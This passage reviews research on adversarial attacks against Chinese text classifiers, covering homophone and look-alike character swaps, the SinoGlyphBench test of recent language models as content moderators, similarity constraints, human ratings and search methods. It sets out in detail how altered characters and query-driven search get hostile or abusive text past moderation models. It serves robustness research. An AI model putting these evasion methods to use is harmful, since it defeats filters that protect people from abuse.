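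The paper's example is 骛 (wù), an uncommon character meaning "gallop" or "pursue". Its closest match is 鹜 (wù), which means "duck", although the paper translates it as "gallop". Chinese writers often confuse the two.

| Positions | What they record | 骛 | 鹜 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | Initial and final | 5J0 | 5J0 |
| 4 | Tone | 4 | 4 |
| 5 | Arrangement of the components | 2 | 2 |
| 6–10 | Four-corner code | 18127 | 18127 |
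| 11 | Number of strokes | C (12) | E (14) |

The four-corner code comes from an old method of ordering dictionaries. It assigns a digit to the kind of stroke in each corner of a character, and a fifth digit distinguishes characters that would otherwise have the same code. Here the upper parts of the two characters are identical, and the lower parts, 马 ("horse") and 鸟 ("bird"), have similar outlines; only the stroke count differs.

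To compare two characters, the attack finds the longest run of matching positions in the sound part and in the shape part. For 骛 and 鹜, the run covers all four positions for sound and six of the seven for shape. This measure is rough because it depends on where the characters differ. If two characters differed only in the third digit of the four-corner code, the longest run in the shape part would be three instead of six. A difference between 12 and 14 strokes also counts the same as one between 12 and 3.

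Wang, Yang and colleagues report that Argot would replace 骛 with 凳 (dèng, "stool") if it matched characters by shape, or with 物 (wù, "object") if it matched them by sound. The joint code ranks both below 鹜, because 凳 sounds different from 骛 and 物 looks different from it. A reader may not notice 鹜, but 凳 or 物 would stand out.

A drawback of the stricter standard is that it gives a low rank to swaps that look wrong but are easy to undo, such as 四机 for 死机 ("crash"). Few characters have a nearly identical counterpart like 鹜. The attack takes a fixed number of the highest-ranked candidates without requiring a minimum similarity, so the list for other characters may contain poor matches.

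The full attack, ISSC, combines the code with a new search method and outperformed Argot and the attack of Liu, Cai and Qi on average. To separate the effects of the code and the search method, Wang, Yang and colleagues also ran the code with an ordinary deletion-based word ranking. The table compares the results of attacks on BERT models, counting changed characters.

| Attack | News: success | News: characters changed | Reviews: success | Reviews: characters changed |
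|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound-shape code, ordinary ranking | 87.88% | 22.28% | 88.27% | 23.23% |
| Argot | 89.39% | 18.73% | 90.41% | 19.40% |
| Liu, Cai and Qi | 90.69% | 18.83% | 92.54% | 22.13% |
| Full ISSC | 93.51% | 13.85% | 96.16% | 13.36% |

With an ordinary ranking, the code did slightly worse than both older attacks and changed more characters. This is still a respectable result, because the code is only one source of replacements, while Argot uses five kinds of edit. But ISSC's lead comes from its search, so any advantage from the code would have to be in how natural the texts look. Wang, Yang and colleagues measured this by using language models to score how similar and how predictable the texts are. Such models process characters as unrelated symbols, so their scores are weak evidence of whether 鹜 looks more natural than 物 to a person.

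### The same text in ordinary and altered characters

SinoGlyphBench, published in September 2026, tests how well recent language models moderate Chinese text with altered characters. Wang, Wang and colleagues took 980 texts from three collections of online comments and assigned each text one of four labels. "Hostile" texts attack a social group, "abusive" ones attack individuals or insult without a clear target, "benign" ones do neither, and "context-dependent" ones are too unclear to judge.

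They then marked the words that decide each text's label, such as an insult or the name of a group. For every text, they made versions with altered characters only in these words, only in the rest of the text, and in both. Each version used either split characters or signs from other scripts, taken from a catalogue they had checked by hand.

Two annotators who saw 572 altered forms in isolation named the original character correctly 99.13% of the time. This shows that the forms are legible, but they are harder to read in a sentence, where a reader must also notice which signs belong together. The result is stronger evidence about splitting characters than about using signs from other scripts, because the published percentages imply that only about 30 of the 572 forms used such signs.

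The researchers tested 12 models, including GPT-5.5, DeepSeek V4 Pro, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Ten of them also received the texts as images. Each comparison paired a model's answer to an altered text with its answer to the original under the same conditions, giving 176,916 pairs.

The share of harmful texts the models missed rose by 6.1 percentage points, and the share of other texts they wrongly flagged rose by 4.7 points. The models kept 75.7% of the decisions they had got right on the originals. All three figures have fairly narrow margins of error, even allowing for the repeated use of the same 980 texts.

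The attack did less damage than the loss of almost a quarter of the correct decisions suggests. Overall accuracy fell by only 5.0 points, from about 50% to 45%, because many wrong answers became right. Some of the lost decisions were changes from "hostile" to "abusive", which would make no difference to a moderator who removes both. Wang, Wang and colleagues do not report how often a model changes its answer when given the same original twice, so an unknown part of the loss may be chance.

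The low starting accuracy reflects how hard the labels are to assign. Two annotators agreed only weakly before they settled their differences, with a kappa of 0.333, where 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement.

The location of the changes mattered.

| Altered characters | Fall in accuracy | Correct decisions kept |
|---|---|---|
| In key words only | 4.4 points | 77.3% |
| In the background only | 2.1 points | 81.6% |
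| In both | 8.5 points | 68.3% |

Altering the key words reduced accuracy about twice as much as altering the background, and the difference remained almost the same after the researchers adjusted for the number of altered characters. This supports the idea behind word-importance ranking, that a few words carry most of the evidence for a label. But altering the background, with every key word intact, still turned 18.4% of the models' correct decisions into errors.

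False alarms, by contrast, rose almost equally in both cases, by 5.1 points when only the key words changed and by 4.8 points when only the background did. Odd-looking characters may themselves make a model more likely to flag a text, wherever they appear.

Signs from other scripts were harder for the models than split characters when the input was text, but not when it was images. The next table shows the average share of correct decisions kept on a smaller set of 157 texts with equal numbers of replaceable characters in the key words and the background.

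| Input | Split characters | Signs from other scripts |
|---|---|---|
| Text (12 models) | 83.6% | 76.2% |
| Image (10 models) | 78.1% | 80.7% |

This fits the way the models take in text. 力 and カ look almost identical on a screen, but one is a Chinese character and the other a Japanese letter, and they have separate codes. When the text is shown as an image, the model can use the resemblance. Images did not help with every attack, however. On split characters, the models kept fewer correct decisions with images than with text. Warning the models in the prompt that the writing might be disguised helped only a little, raising the averages by between 0.9 and 1.5 points.

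Altered shapes are a serious problem for some recent models and a minor one for others, a difference the averages hide. With text input and changes in both the key words and the background, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview kept 98.1% of its correct decisions on split characters and 91.5% on signs from other scripts. GPT-5.5 kept 83.0% and 66.7%, and Intern-S1-Pro, a large Chinese model, kept 51.9% and 43.3%.

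### Fixed changes and searched attacks

The 24.3% of correct decisions lost in SinoGlyphBench is not an attack success rate, and comparing it with Liu, Cai and Qi's 43.21% or 60.23% would be misleading. Their attack adapts its changes to the victim model's output, while SinoGlyphBench fixes its changes in advance and gives every model the same texts.

Searching over altered versions of a text can make an attack much more successful. If each version has an independent 20% chance of changing a model's label, an attacker who tries five will succeed at least once 67% of the time (1 − 0.8⁵). The rates in SinoGlyphBench measure how well models classify altered text that nobody has tuned against them. An attacker who could choose among many such versions would do at least as well against the same model, and probably much better.

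ISSC succeeded on 96.16% of reviews when it could query the BERT model it was attacking. When Wang, Yang and colleagues built the texts against DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, and then gave them to BERT, its accuracy fell only from 95.50% to 80.04%. Similarly, when Liu, Zhang and colleagues used Argot to alter 300 spam messages without querying Baidu's commercial filter, 30% got through. These texts still came from a search against a different model, so they fall between an attack that searches against its target and a fixed test.

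The closest comparison for SinoGlyphBench is the test by Yang and colleagues, which also used fixed changes. Splitting the characters of toxic words lowered the average detection rate of their nine models by 16.8 points, from 86.2% to 69.4%. In SinoGlyphBench, the share of missed harmful texts rose by only 6.1 points on average, and by 12.5 points when both the key words and the background changed.

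Newer models may account for part of this difference, but the two tests also differ in design. SinoGlyphBench alters only characters in its catalogue, so parts of a key word may stay unchanged. Its "original" texts also keep any disguises already in the source collections, one of which consists of comments with phonetic substitutions. If a model already misses a harmful text in its original form, changing the characters cannot lower the model's detection rate any further on that text.

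## Constraints on fluency and meaning, and what human readers say

An attack that can query its target repeatedly will usually find some altered text that changes the label. Constraints limit which alterations it may try, so they largely determine whether the result keeps the original meaning. Liu, Cai and Qi applied three constraints, then asked four volunteers to rate the texts that met them.

### The three constraints

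One constraint forbids changing stop words, and another forbids changing the same word twice. Liu, Cai and Qi protect stop words such as "but" and "I" because replacing a conjunction or pronoun often changes what a sentence means. Without the second constraint, repeated substitutions could gradually change a word's meaning, for example from "terrible" to "poor", then "modest", then "humble".

Both constraints concern the word that the attack wants to replace, and neither checks the replacement. The third constraint does so by comparing the text before and after the change. It uses a sentence encoder, a neural network that turns a text into a list of numbers and should give similar lists to texts with similar meanings. Liu, Cai and Qi chose the Multilingual Universal Sentence Encoder (MUSE), which handles several languages, including Chinese. If u is the list for the original text and v the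 list for the changed one, their cosine similarity is

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (‖u‖ × ‖v‖).

Here u · v is the sum of the products of matching numbers, and ‖u‖ is the length of u, the square root of the sum of its squared numbers. The similarity is 1 when the two lists point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. The attack keeps a changed text only if the similarity is above 0.9.

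Real encoders produce hundreds of numbers per text, but two are enough to show the calculation. Suppose the encoder turns the original text into the vector (4, 3), which has length 5. A changed text with the vector (3, 4), also of length 5, has a similarity to the original of (12 + 12) / 25 = 0.96 and passes. Another with the vector (5, 12), of length 13, has a similarity of (20 + 36) / 65 = 0.86, so the attack discards it.

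### A large effect on reviews and almost none on news

The table shows Liu, Cai and Qi's results for each attack. Each cell gives the figure without the similarity constraint, then the figure with it.

| Source of replacements | Reviews: success | Reviews: words changed | News: success | News: words changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HowNet | 81.20 → 56.49% | 32.54 → 27.99% | 74.94 → 75.00% | 37.35 → 36.59% |
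| Masked language model | 53.67 → 48.03% | 40.33 → 28.71% | 75.40 → 75.79% | 40.88 → 40.93% |
| Same sound | 74.14 → 49.57% | 54.67 → 38.22% | 86.21 → 86.21% | 49.63 → 49.58% |
| Similar shape | 43.21 → 31.02% | 45.73 → 36.63% | 60.23 → 59.81% | 46.47 → 46.60% |
| All four (composite) | 96.00 → 87.50% | 41.05 → 31.74% | 98.16 → 98.02% | 39.06 → 38.74% |

With the constraint applied, the HowNet and homophone attacks each lost almost 25 percentage points on reviews, while the shape attack lost 12 and the masked language model lost fewer than six. HowNet's lead over the masked model therefore shrinks from 27 points to eight, and the homophone attack's lead from 20 to less than two. The significant advantage over the masked model that Liu, Cai and Qi claim for homophones thus disappears on reviews.

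The constraint also reduced the share of words changed, most of all for homophones. Liu, Cai and Qi explain that it limits how far an attack can alter a text. If the averages cover only successful attacks, the share also fell because texts that need many changes are the most likely to fail the similarity test and be excluded.

The search may cause part of the fall in success. In the published pseudocode, the attack stops at the first word for which no candidate meets the constraints, even if other words remain. If the experiments followed the pseudocode, one such word was enough to make an attack fail.

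On news, no success rate changed by half a percentage point or more. The tiny increases for HowNet and the masked model do not mean that the constraint helped, because the runs with and without it probably covered slightly different texts. All five success rates without the constraint correspond to whole numbers of successes out of 435 texts, but most of the rates with it do not.

### Why the constraint may not have applied to news

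A similarity constraint should affect short texts more than long ones, because a single replacement is a larger share of a short text. Yet the constraint did not lower the homophone attack's success rate on the news items, even though the attack changed half of their words.

The settings in TextAttack's Chinese tutorial may explain this. They use the same threshold of 0.9, but compare only a window of 15 words around the latest change and skip any text shorter than the window. TextAttack's source code gives a skipped text a similarity of 1, so it passes however much the attack has changed it. The 20 headlines in the tutorial average 9.3 words, and the eight news items that Liu, Cai and Qi print as examples are all shorter than 15 words. If their experiments used the tutorial's settings, the similarity constraint had no effect on most of the news items.

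This is an inference, since Liu, Cai and Qi mention neither a window nor a rule for short texts. They also describe the news dataset as containing summaries and opening paragraphs, which would often be longer than 15 words. But the printed examples are all the length of a headline, and it is hard to see how else a working constraint could have had so little effect on five different attacks.

The same settings would have exempted some of the reviews. The complaint about a phone that crashes has only seven words, so the attack could have changed it freely, while the encoder would have checked the longer hotel review about the missing Wi-Fi. If the experiments on reviews used these settings, their results understate how much the constraint reduces success when it applies to every text.

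TextAttack includes a ready-made Chinese attack that combines the four sources of replacements. Its only constraints are the stop-word and repeat rules, so it does not check similarity by default. A developer who tests a classifier with it should therefore compare the result with the 96.00% that the composite attack reached on reviews without a similarity check, rather than the 87.50% it reached with one.

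### A headline that meets all the constraints

An example in TextAttack's tutorial shows that an attack can change a headline's meaning and still pass the constraints. In the original headline, 朝鲜谴责韩国前方部队打出反朝口号, North Korea condemns South Korean troops over their anti-North slogans. The masked language model replaced three of its eight words: 朝鲜 ("North Korea") with 中国 ("China"), 韩国 ("South Korea") with 日本 ("Japan"), and 反朝 ("anti-North") with 侵略 ("aggression"). The classifier went from 100% confidence in international news to 66% confidence in mainland China politics.

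None of the three words is a stop word, and the attack changed each only once. The attack left out the similarity constraint, but including it would have made no difference at the tutorial's settings, because an eight-word headline is shorter than the window.

Each replacement fits its place, since a country replaces a country and one hostile description replaces another. Together, the replacements make a coherent story about different countries. This is likely when a masked model changes several words in turn, because it predicts each new word from the text as already altered. Once "China" is in the sentence, later replacements tend to complete the new story.

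The correct label for the new headline is uncertain. An editor could file a dispute between China and Japan under international news or, because China is protesting, under mainland politics. If mainland politics is correct, the classifier labeled both headlines correctly, so the attack failed.

A homophone in the same position would have been much safer. If an attack replaced the 朝 (cháo) of 朝鲜 with 潮 (cháo, "tide"), the result, 潮鲜, would not be a word, and readers would easily recognise it as North Korea.

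### What a sentence encoder can detect

Where the similarity constraint applies, its value depends on whether the encoder's scores reflect meaning. Chiang and Lee (2022), in *Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really Synonym Substitution Attacks?*, tested this on English news texts that TextFooler had attacked. They filled the positions TextFooler had changed with new words, using one kind per run, such as synonyms, antonyms or random words. They then measured similarity to the original in 15-word windows with the Universal Sentence Encoder, which many English attacks use.

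Antonyms scored almost as high as synonyms. Even with up to ten random common words in the text, the average similarity stayed at roughly 0.8 or more. The scores for the different kinds of replacement overlapped so much that no threshold could separate good replacements from bad ones. Chiang and Lee point out that this constraint requires encoders to distinguish between sentences that share most of their words, which developers rarely train them to do.

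They did not test the multilingual encoder or any Chinese text. They say that attacks in other languages that use the same kinds of constraint will probably have the same problems, but that this needs checking in each language.

A threshold of 0.9 may also be less strict than it sounds. Morris and colleagues chose theirs by having ten people judge each of 100 altered English texts at each of five thresholds from 0.95 to 0.99. On average, the judges agreed that the meaning was the same only when the threshold reached about 0.98. The two numbers are not directly comparable, because Morris and colleagues used a different encoder, based on BERT. But Liu, Cai and Qi do not explain how they chose 0.9, and they report no such test for Chinese.

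Morris and colleagues also required each replacement word to be close to the original word. This word check mattered more than the sentence check. The attack succeeded on 13.9% of IMDB film reviews with all their constraints in place, 45.0% without the sentence check, and 87.1% without the word check. Liu, Cai and Qi have no equivalent of the word check, since their HowNet attack takes the five nearest words however distant they are. A minimum HowNet score would be easy to add, but it would still allow the antonyms that HowNet's measure scores as close synonyms.

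A constraint based on a sentence encoder can reject some of a homophone attack's best replacements, in addition to accepting a synonym attack's worst ones. Like a classifier, the encoder receives text without its pronunciation, so it may give a low score to a sentence that replaces 死机 ("crash") with 四机 ("four machine"), even though readers easily understand it.

### How readers rated the Chinese texts

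For the human evaluation, Liu, Cai and Qi took 30 successful adversarial texts from each attack, all made from the same set of originals. Four volunteers rated them from 1 to 5 for consistency, which is how well the original label still fits the altered text, and for fluency, which is how coherent the text is.

| Source of replacements | Reviews: consistency | Reviews: fluency | News: consistency | News: fluency |
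|---|---|---|---|---|
| HowNet | 2.94 | 2.69 | 3.10 | 3.07 |
| Masked language model | 3.41 | 3.70 | 3.20 | 3.90 |
| Same sound | 4.44 | 4.31 | 4.43 | 3.57 |
| Similar shape | 3.75 | 3.31 | 3.90 | 3.73 |
| All four (composite) | 3.13 | 2.94 | 2.97 | 3.43 |

Homophones kept the original label best on both tasks, far ahead of HowNet and the masked model. HowNet had the lowest scores on reviews and the lowest fluency on news, where the composite attack had the lowest consistency.

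The news results also show that fluency and consistency do not always go together. The masked model's texts were the most fluent but scored only 3.20 for consistency, as one would expect when "North Korea" is replaced with "China", for example. Homophones made the news items less fluent but left little doubt about the label.

The scores are uncertain in several ways. Liu, Cai and Qi also list each attack's loss of fluency, which appears to be 5 minus its fluency score, but four of the ten figures do not fit that formula. For the composite attack on news, the listed loss implies a fluency score of 2.47 rather than the reported 3.43. Subtracting from 5 also assumes that the original texts were perfectly fluent, but the volunteers apparently did not rate them, and online reviews often contain clumsy sentences before any attack.

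Each attack may also have received fewer than the 120 ratings expected if four volunteers each rated 30 texts. All ten averages for news match possible averages of 30 whole-number ratings, which would rarely happen by chance with 120 ratings, so the volunteers may have divided the texts among themselves. With 30 ratings per attack, a difference of 0.2 or 0.3 points means little, but the gap of more than 1.3 points in consistency between homophones and HowNet would still be hard to explain by chance.

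The volunteers only saw texts from the attacks with the similarity constraint. On reviews, nobody therefore rated the looser version of the homophone attack, which changed more than half of the words. On news, the constraint had almost no effect, so the volunteers probably saw texts much like those the attack produces without it. The homophone versions of the news texts still scored 4.43 for consistency, even with about half of their words changed. This is better evidence for homophones than the similar score on reviews.

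The ratings also suggest that the encoder constraint is too strict on homophones, too lenient on HowNet, or both. On reviews, it eliminated about a third of the homophone attack's successes and slightly less than a third of HowNet's. If the encoder's scores matched human judgment, it should have rejected far more HowNet texts, since readers found even the remaining ones much worse. This evidence is not conclusive, because the rejected homophone texts may have been less readable than the accepted ones. Asking people to rate the rejected texts as well would settle the question.

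### Argot's readers

Zhang and colleagues reported even better ratings for Argot, which mostly changes characters by sound and shape or reorders them. They showed 50 altered texts to 25 native speakers, half of them women and most about 24 years old. They reported that 84% found the texts readable and 91% gave them the same label as the originals. On a scale from 0 to 5, the speakers gave the texts an average of 4.6 for how well they preserved the original.

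These readers saw each altered text next to its original, which makes it easy to spot a wrong character and work out the right label, even if the altered text would be confusing by itself. Someone reading a review on a shopping site has no original to consult. The scores therefore show that readers could match the two texts, but are weaker evidence that they could have understood the altered one alone.

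The ratings also come from Argot's attacks on older networks, which changed far fewer characters than its later attacks on BERT. In their longer paper, Liu, Zhang and colleagues report the same 2020 ratings, with no new study of the more heavily altered texts. A text with every third character changed is probably harder to read, so the figures of 84% and 91% should not be applied to the attacks on BERT.

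The judges in the sentence-piece study and the readers of SemAttack's headlines also chose the original label in most cases. Language models helped select the replacements in both studies, so the low scores for HowNet and the masked model in Liu, Cai and Qi's study do not generalize to every meaning-based attack. But the studies used different tasks and questions, and none compared its attack with the others under the same conditions.

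### Larger studies of English attacks

Studies of English attacks have used many more readers, and their results are less favourable than those the attacks' inventors usually report. Morris and colleagues took 100 successful texts for each combination of attack and dataset. For each text, they asked ten online workers to rate the statement "The changes between these two passages preserve the original meaning" from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). They had set 4 ("agree") as the minimum for a valid example. TextFooler's texts averaged 3.28, and those of an older genetic attack averaged 2.70.

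The wording of the question affects the answer. Morris and colleagues warn that people asked how "similar" two texts are tend to give high ratings when the texts share most of their words, even if the meaning differs. Argot's readers scored each text against its original, so their average of 4.6 may be too high for this reason. People also disagree about meaning. On average, only about five of the ten workers chose the most popular answer.

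*How do humans perceive adversarial text?* (Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2023) reports a larger study, with 378 participants, nine attacks and more than 3,000 English texts of up to 50 words. Participants first saw a mixture of original and altered reviews, one at a time, and decided whether each was positive or negative and whether a computer had altered it. Later they compared altered texts with their originals. The table shows the five attacks closest to the Chinese work.

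| Attack | Source of replacements | Correct label | Suspected of alteration | Meaning preserved (1–4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BAE | BERT | 55.4% | 50.6% | 1.70 |
| Zang and colleagues | HowNet | 63.5% | 68.5% | 1.99 |
| BERT-Attack | BERT | 71.1% | 63.9% | 2.07 |
| PWWS | WordNet | 74.8% | 65.5% | 2.09 |
| TextFooler | Word embedding | 85.9% | 61.5% | 2.47 |
| All nine attacks | – | 71.86% | 60.33% | 2.11 |
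| Original texts | – | 88.78% | 21.43% | – |

Guessing between two labels would be right half of the time, so BAE's texts left readers with little idea of the original sentiment. Liu, Cai and Qi's masked-language-model attack is based on BAE. Readers labelled the HowNet attack's texts only somewhat more accurately, and those texts aroused the most suspicion of all nine attacks. In both languages, readers often found that replacements from masked language models and HowNet had damaged the text, although HowNet did worse in the Chinese study and BAE did worse in the English one.

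Dyrmishi and colleagues also found that the share of words changed had no measurable effect on whether readers gave the correct label, although texts with more changes seemed less natural and less clear. A single badly chosen word can reverse the sentiment of a review, so a low perturbation rate does not guarantee that an adversarial example is valid.

Their results also show why a study should include unaltered texts. Readers mislabelled 11% of the originals and suspected 21% of them of being altered, and the originals scored only 3.44 out of 4 for clarity. Without these figures, some of the difficulty readers have with ordinary texts would be mistaken for damage from the attacks. The study is limited to sentiment, and it samples small and large changes equally often, which may not match what the attacks usually produce.

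### Where the substitutions go wrong

Attacks often damage a text by replacing a word with a synonym for the wrong sense of it. For "recommend" in the film review "I highly recommend it", WordNet lists "commend", which fits the intended sense, but also "urge", which fits a different one. Chiang and Lee examined 26,600 words that PWWS had replaced in 4,140 news texts. Only 20.2% of the replacements were synonyms in the right sense, and 75.4% were synonyms in another sense. Nearly all the rest were different forms of the same word, such as another tense of a verb.

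Embeddings and language models offered even fewer true synonyms. Among 30 candidates per word, Chiang and Lee found an average of 0.22 synonyms in the right sense from TextFooler's embedding and 0.08 from BERT when it filled a masked gap. These counts are approximate because a program identified the intended sense and WordNet doesn't list every acceptable replacement. But with fewer than one good synonym per word on average, the constraints must reject nearly all the candidates, and the encoder does this poorly.

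The HowNet attack in Chinese has the same weakness as PWWS, since it does not identify the sense of a word before looking for its neighbours. Nobody has published a similar count for it. Chinese verbs do not change form for tense or person, which avoids one of the problems in English. Chiang and Lee found that a popular grammar checker misses most wrong verb forms. When they introduced an average of 4.37 such errors per text, it reported 0.97. A Chinese attack cannot exploit these missed errors, but it would need a different tool to catch sentences that are ungrammatical for other reasons.

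More recent attacks have not solved the problem. *Robustness of Misinformation Classification Systems to Adversarial Examples Through BeamAttack* (Fazla, Krauter and colleagues, 2025) describes an extended version of an earlier attack. The extended version explores several partly altered texts at once, takes replacements from a masked language model, and can delete words. In tests on fact-checking texts, it fooled an adversarially trained model every time. The altered texts averaged 0.84 on an automatic measure of similarity in meaning that runs from 0 to 1.

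Human judges at a research competition disagreed with the program, finding that only 7% of the attack's texts preserved the original meaning, while 63% changed it and 30% made no sense. Almost all of the texts they saw came from attacks on that same model. Fazla and colleagues suspect that the masked model caused most of the changes in meaning, since it proposes words that fit the sentence, including antonyms. They also suspect that deleting words caused much of the nonsense. Fact-checking is also especially hard for a word-substitution attack, because changing one name or number can change the claim. The headline about China and Japan has the same problem.

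### Language models as judges

Human studies are slow and expensive, so some researchers now use a large language model to assess the altered texts. *LBA* (2026) presents an English attack that uses only the victim classifier's labels, not its confidence scores, and uses GPT-4o to compare it with four earlier attacks of the same kind. GPT-4o labelled 91.5% of the original film reviews correctly. By its assessment, 60.6% to 66.2% of the altered reviews kept their label and 28% to 38% were fluent, depending on the attack.

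These figures are close to what Dyrmishi and colleagues found with human readers for the weaker English attacks. But they are hard to interpret, because GPT-4o is also a language model and altered text can mislead it too. When it assigns a different label, the meaning may have changed, or the attack may have fooled a second model. Only a comparison with human readers can distinguish these two cases.

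This uncertainty would be much greater for Chinese homophones. GPT-4o often failed to recover idioms that had been rewritten with homophones, even though Chinese students could read them. If used as a judge, it could therefore reject many of the texts that human raters considered most faithful to the original. A model that reasons before answering might do better, but researchers would still need to check its ratings against those of native speakers who had not seen the originals.

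## Combining replacements and choosing which words to change

An attack that combines several sources of replacements has more ways to fool a classifier, but also far more altered texts to search. A ten-word review with five replacements per word has 60,466,175 altered versions, by the formula given earlier, (S + 1)ⁿ − 1. If four sources each supply five replacements per word, the review has about 16.7 trillion.

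A greedy attack with a fixed ranking tries very few of these. For the ten-word review with five replacements per word, it needs at most 61 queries: one for the original, ten for the ranking and up to 50 for the candidates. With 20 replacements per word, the maximum rises to only 211, so pooling sources is practical.

### The composite attack

The composite attack of Liu, Cai and Qi uses the same greedy search as their other attacks, but for each word it pools the replacements from HowNet, the masked language model, the homophone list and the list of look-alikes. It keeps the most damaging replacement that meets the constraints, then moves to the next word, so one altered text can contain a homophone, a rare synonym and a look-alike.

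The composite attack succeeded on 96.00% of reviews and 98.16% of news items, changing about 40% of the words on both tasks. The best single sources were HowNet on reviews (81.20%) and homophones on news (86.21%). With the similarity rule, the composite attack still succeeded on 87.50% of reviews and 98.02% of news items. Liu, Cai and Qi write that it reached 87.50% without increasing the perturbation rate. On reviews it changed 31.74% of the words, slightly below the four single sources' average of about 33% but more than HowNet or the masked model changed alone.

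Their paper is unclear about what happens when a word has no permitted replacement. The pseudocode ends the search there, as noted earlier, but in the prose description an attack that has not yet changed the label goes on to the next word. The pseudocode in *Searching for a Search Method* (Yoo, Morris and colleagues, 2020), an English study that Qi also co-wrote, has the same stopping rule, so Liu, Cai and Qi may have carried it over.

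The experiments probably did not follow the pseudocode exactly. Stop words never have a permitted replacement, so an attack that ranked them with the other words would have ended at the first one, which would make the 96% success rate hard to explain. The discrepancy matters more under the similarity rule. Each change moves the text further from the original, so one word may have no acceptable replacement while a less important word still has one.

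### Why pooling almost has to help

For the first word, the composite attack's pool contains every candidate that any single source would offer, apart from differences in the random draws of homophones and look-alikes. Its most damaging candidate is therefore at least as damaging as any single source's. If HowNet alone can change the label by replacing that word, the composite attack can too.

This guarantee holds only for the first word. The replacement that does the most damage there may leave a sentence in which later replacements do less damage. The composite attack can therefore fail on a text where an attack using a single source of replacements would have succeeded, but its longer list of candidates should make this uncommon.

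A harder test of the composite attack would compare it with running the four single attacks separately and counting a text as fooled if any of them succeeds. If their failures were independent, the separate attacks would fool the classifier on 98.7% of reviews without the similarity rule and 92.1% with it, both higher than the composite attack achieved. The real figures would be lower, because some texts are hard for every method. Liu, Cai and Qi do not report these figures, so it is unclear whether mixing sources within one text beats four separate attempts. They also did not test a single source with as many candidates as the whole pool.

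### The cost in fluency

Liu, Cai and Qi say that the composite attack has the highest success rate "without a significant trade-off in fluency". The human ratings described earlier contradict this for reviews, where the composite texts scored 2.94 out of 5 for fluency and the homophone texts scored 4.31. For news, the composite texts scored only about half a point below those of the best attack, though the composite score is doubtful.

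Liu, Cai and Qi suspect that HowNet's replacements are responsible. This is likely, because the search picks the most damaging candidate regardless of how it reads, and HowNet was the most successful single source on reviews. Mixing the sources may also do harm, because readers rely on the surrounding words to recover a homophone, and a strange synonym nearby makes those words less helpful.

The number of changes probably matters too. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested CMAttack in *Multimodal adversarial example generation method for Chinese text classification*. CMAttack also combines several kinds of replacement, but it changed only 16.6% of the text in shopping reviews. Readers rated the altered reviews 4.2 for fluency and the originals 4.7. They labelled 94.0% of the altered reviews correctly, compared with 95.2% of the originals. The two studies used different raters and texts, but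 the results suggest that a mixed attack can stay readable if it makes few changes.

### The weakness of a fixed order

A word ranking made at the start goes out of date once the attack alters the text. In an invented example, a review calls a phone both 糟糕 ("terrible") and 垃圾 ("rubbish"), and the classifier gives "negative" a probability of 0.95. Hiding only one of these words lowers the probability just to 0.93 because the other remains, so both rank low. Hiding both lowers it to 0.40. An attack with a fixed ranking reaches this pair only after making several less useful changes. If it ranked the words again after replacing one of the two, the other would move to the top.

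Zhan, Zheng and colleagues (2022), in *PARSE*, measured how easily such rankings change in English. They removed the least important word from a text, ranked the remaining words again and counted how many had changed rank. On average over three classifiers, 45.5% of the words changed rank in film reviews of about 18 words, and 72.4% in Yelp reviews of about 130 words. Most of these words swapped places with others of similar importance, so the rankings were more reliable than the percentages suggest.

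Yoo and colleagues compared search methods while keeping the candidates and constraints the same. The table shows their results for attacks that use HowNet replacements against an English BERT model. Query counts are averages over successful attacks.

| Search method | Short film reviews: success | Queries | Yelp reviews: success | Queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random order | 48.8% | 49 | 72.3% | 279 |
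| Fixed ranking with UNK | 53.6% | 58 | 92.3% | 344 |
| Fixed ranking, weighted by best replacement | 73.6% | 205 | 95.1% | 1,300 |
| Greedy, reconsidering every word after each change | 78.6% | 214 | 93.2% | 3,668 |
| Beam search, keeping the eight best texts | 81.2% | 632 | 95.6% | 19,810 |
| Genetic algorithm | 80.0% | 1,670 | 89.3% | 11,015 |
| Particle swarm | 82.4% | 2,039 | 96.6% | 62,346 |

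On short reviews, reconsidering every word raised the success rate by 25 percentage points over the fixed ranking. On long reviews, it added less than one point and took more than ten times as many queries, even though rankings are less stable in long texts. Long reviews probably contain enough words for the attack to succeed even with a poor ranking.

The weighted ranking in the third row is a compromise, and TextAttack uses it in its ready-made Chinese attack instead of the UNK ranking in the paper. If sᵢ is the UNK score of word i, TextAttack ranks the words by

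softmax(sᵢ) × the highest value of (1 − probability of the original label) that any replacement for word i achieves.

The softmax of sᵢ is e^sᵢ divided by the sum of e^sⱼ over all ranked words j. Since the scores sᵢ lie between 0 and 1, this factor can be at most 2.7 times as large for one word as for another, so the effect of the best replacement usually influences the ranking more. A word with no permitted replacement scores zero and goes to the end of the ranking. The order is still fixed once the attack begins. For a ten-word text with 20 candidates per word, the ranking takes 210 queries instead of ten.

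Other English studies differ on how much search effort is worthwhile. In *Don't Search for a Search Method*, Berger, Riezler and colleagues (2021) found that an optimisation-based search brought no improvement under constraints. Simple rules that picked nearby words without querying the victim model had substantial success with about a tenth of the queries. Berger and colleagues concluded that the usual benchmark tasks are too easy and the constraints too strict for meaningful research on such attacks.

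Belde, Ramkumar and Rusert (2025), in *Overcoming Black-box Attack Inefficiency with Hybrid and Dynamic Select Algorithms*, instead tried to rank words with fewer queries by finding the most important sentence before testing its words. On long film reviews, this reduced the average number of queries against DistilBERT from 425 to 362, while the success rate fell from 99% to 98%. It saved no queries against Llama 3, a larger language model.

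### The immune algorithm

Wang, Yang and colleagues replaced the fixed order in their Chinese attack, ISSC, with a search modelled on the immune system. It works on a population of 40 altered texts at once and judges each text X by

S(X) = J(X) − 0.5 × ρ(X).

J(X) is 1 minus the probability that the victim model assigns to the original label. ρ(X) is the share of the population, including X, that differs from X in at most three words. The search rewards texts that reduce the model's confidence in the original label and penalises those that resemble many others, which helps to keep all 40 texts from converging on the same poor solution.

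The attack first makes 40 copies of the original and replaces one randomly chosen word in each, using candidates from the sound-shape code. It then repeats these steps for up to 30 rounds:

1. **Cloning and mutation.** The attack makes five copies of each of the 20 texts with the highest S. Each copy has a 70% chance of receiving another random replacement and otherwise stays the same. Only the best of the five survives.
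2. **Vaccination.** In each of the other 20 texts, every word has a 50% chance of changing to the corresponding word in the best text found so far.
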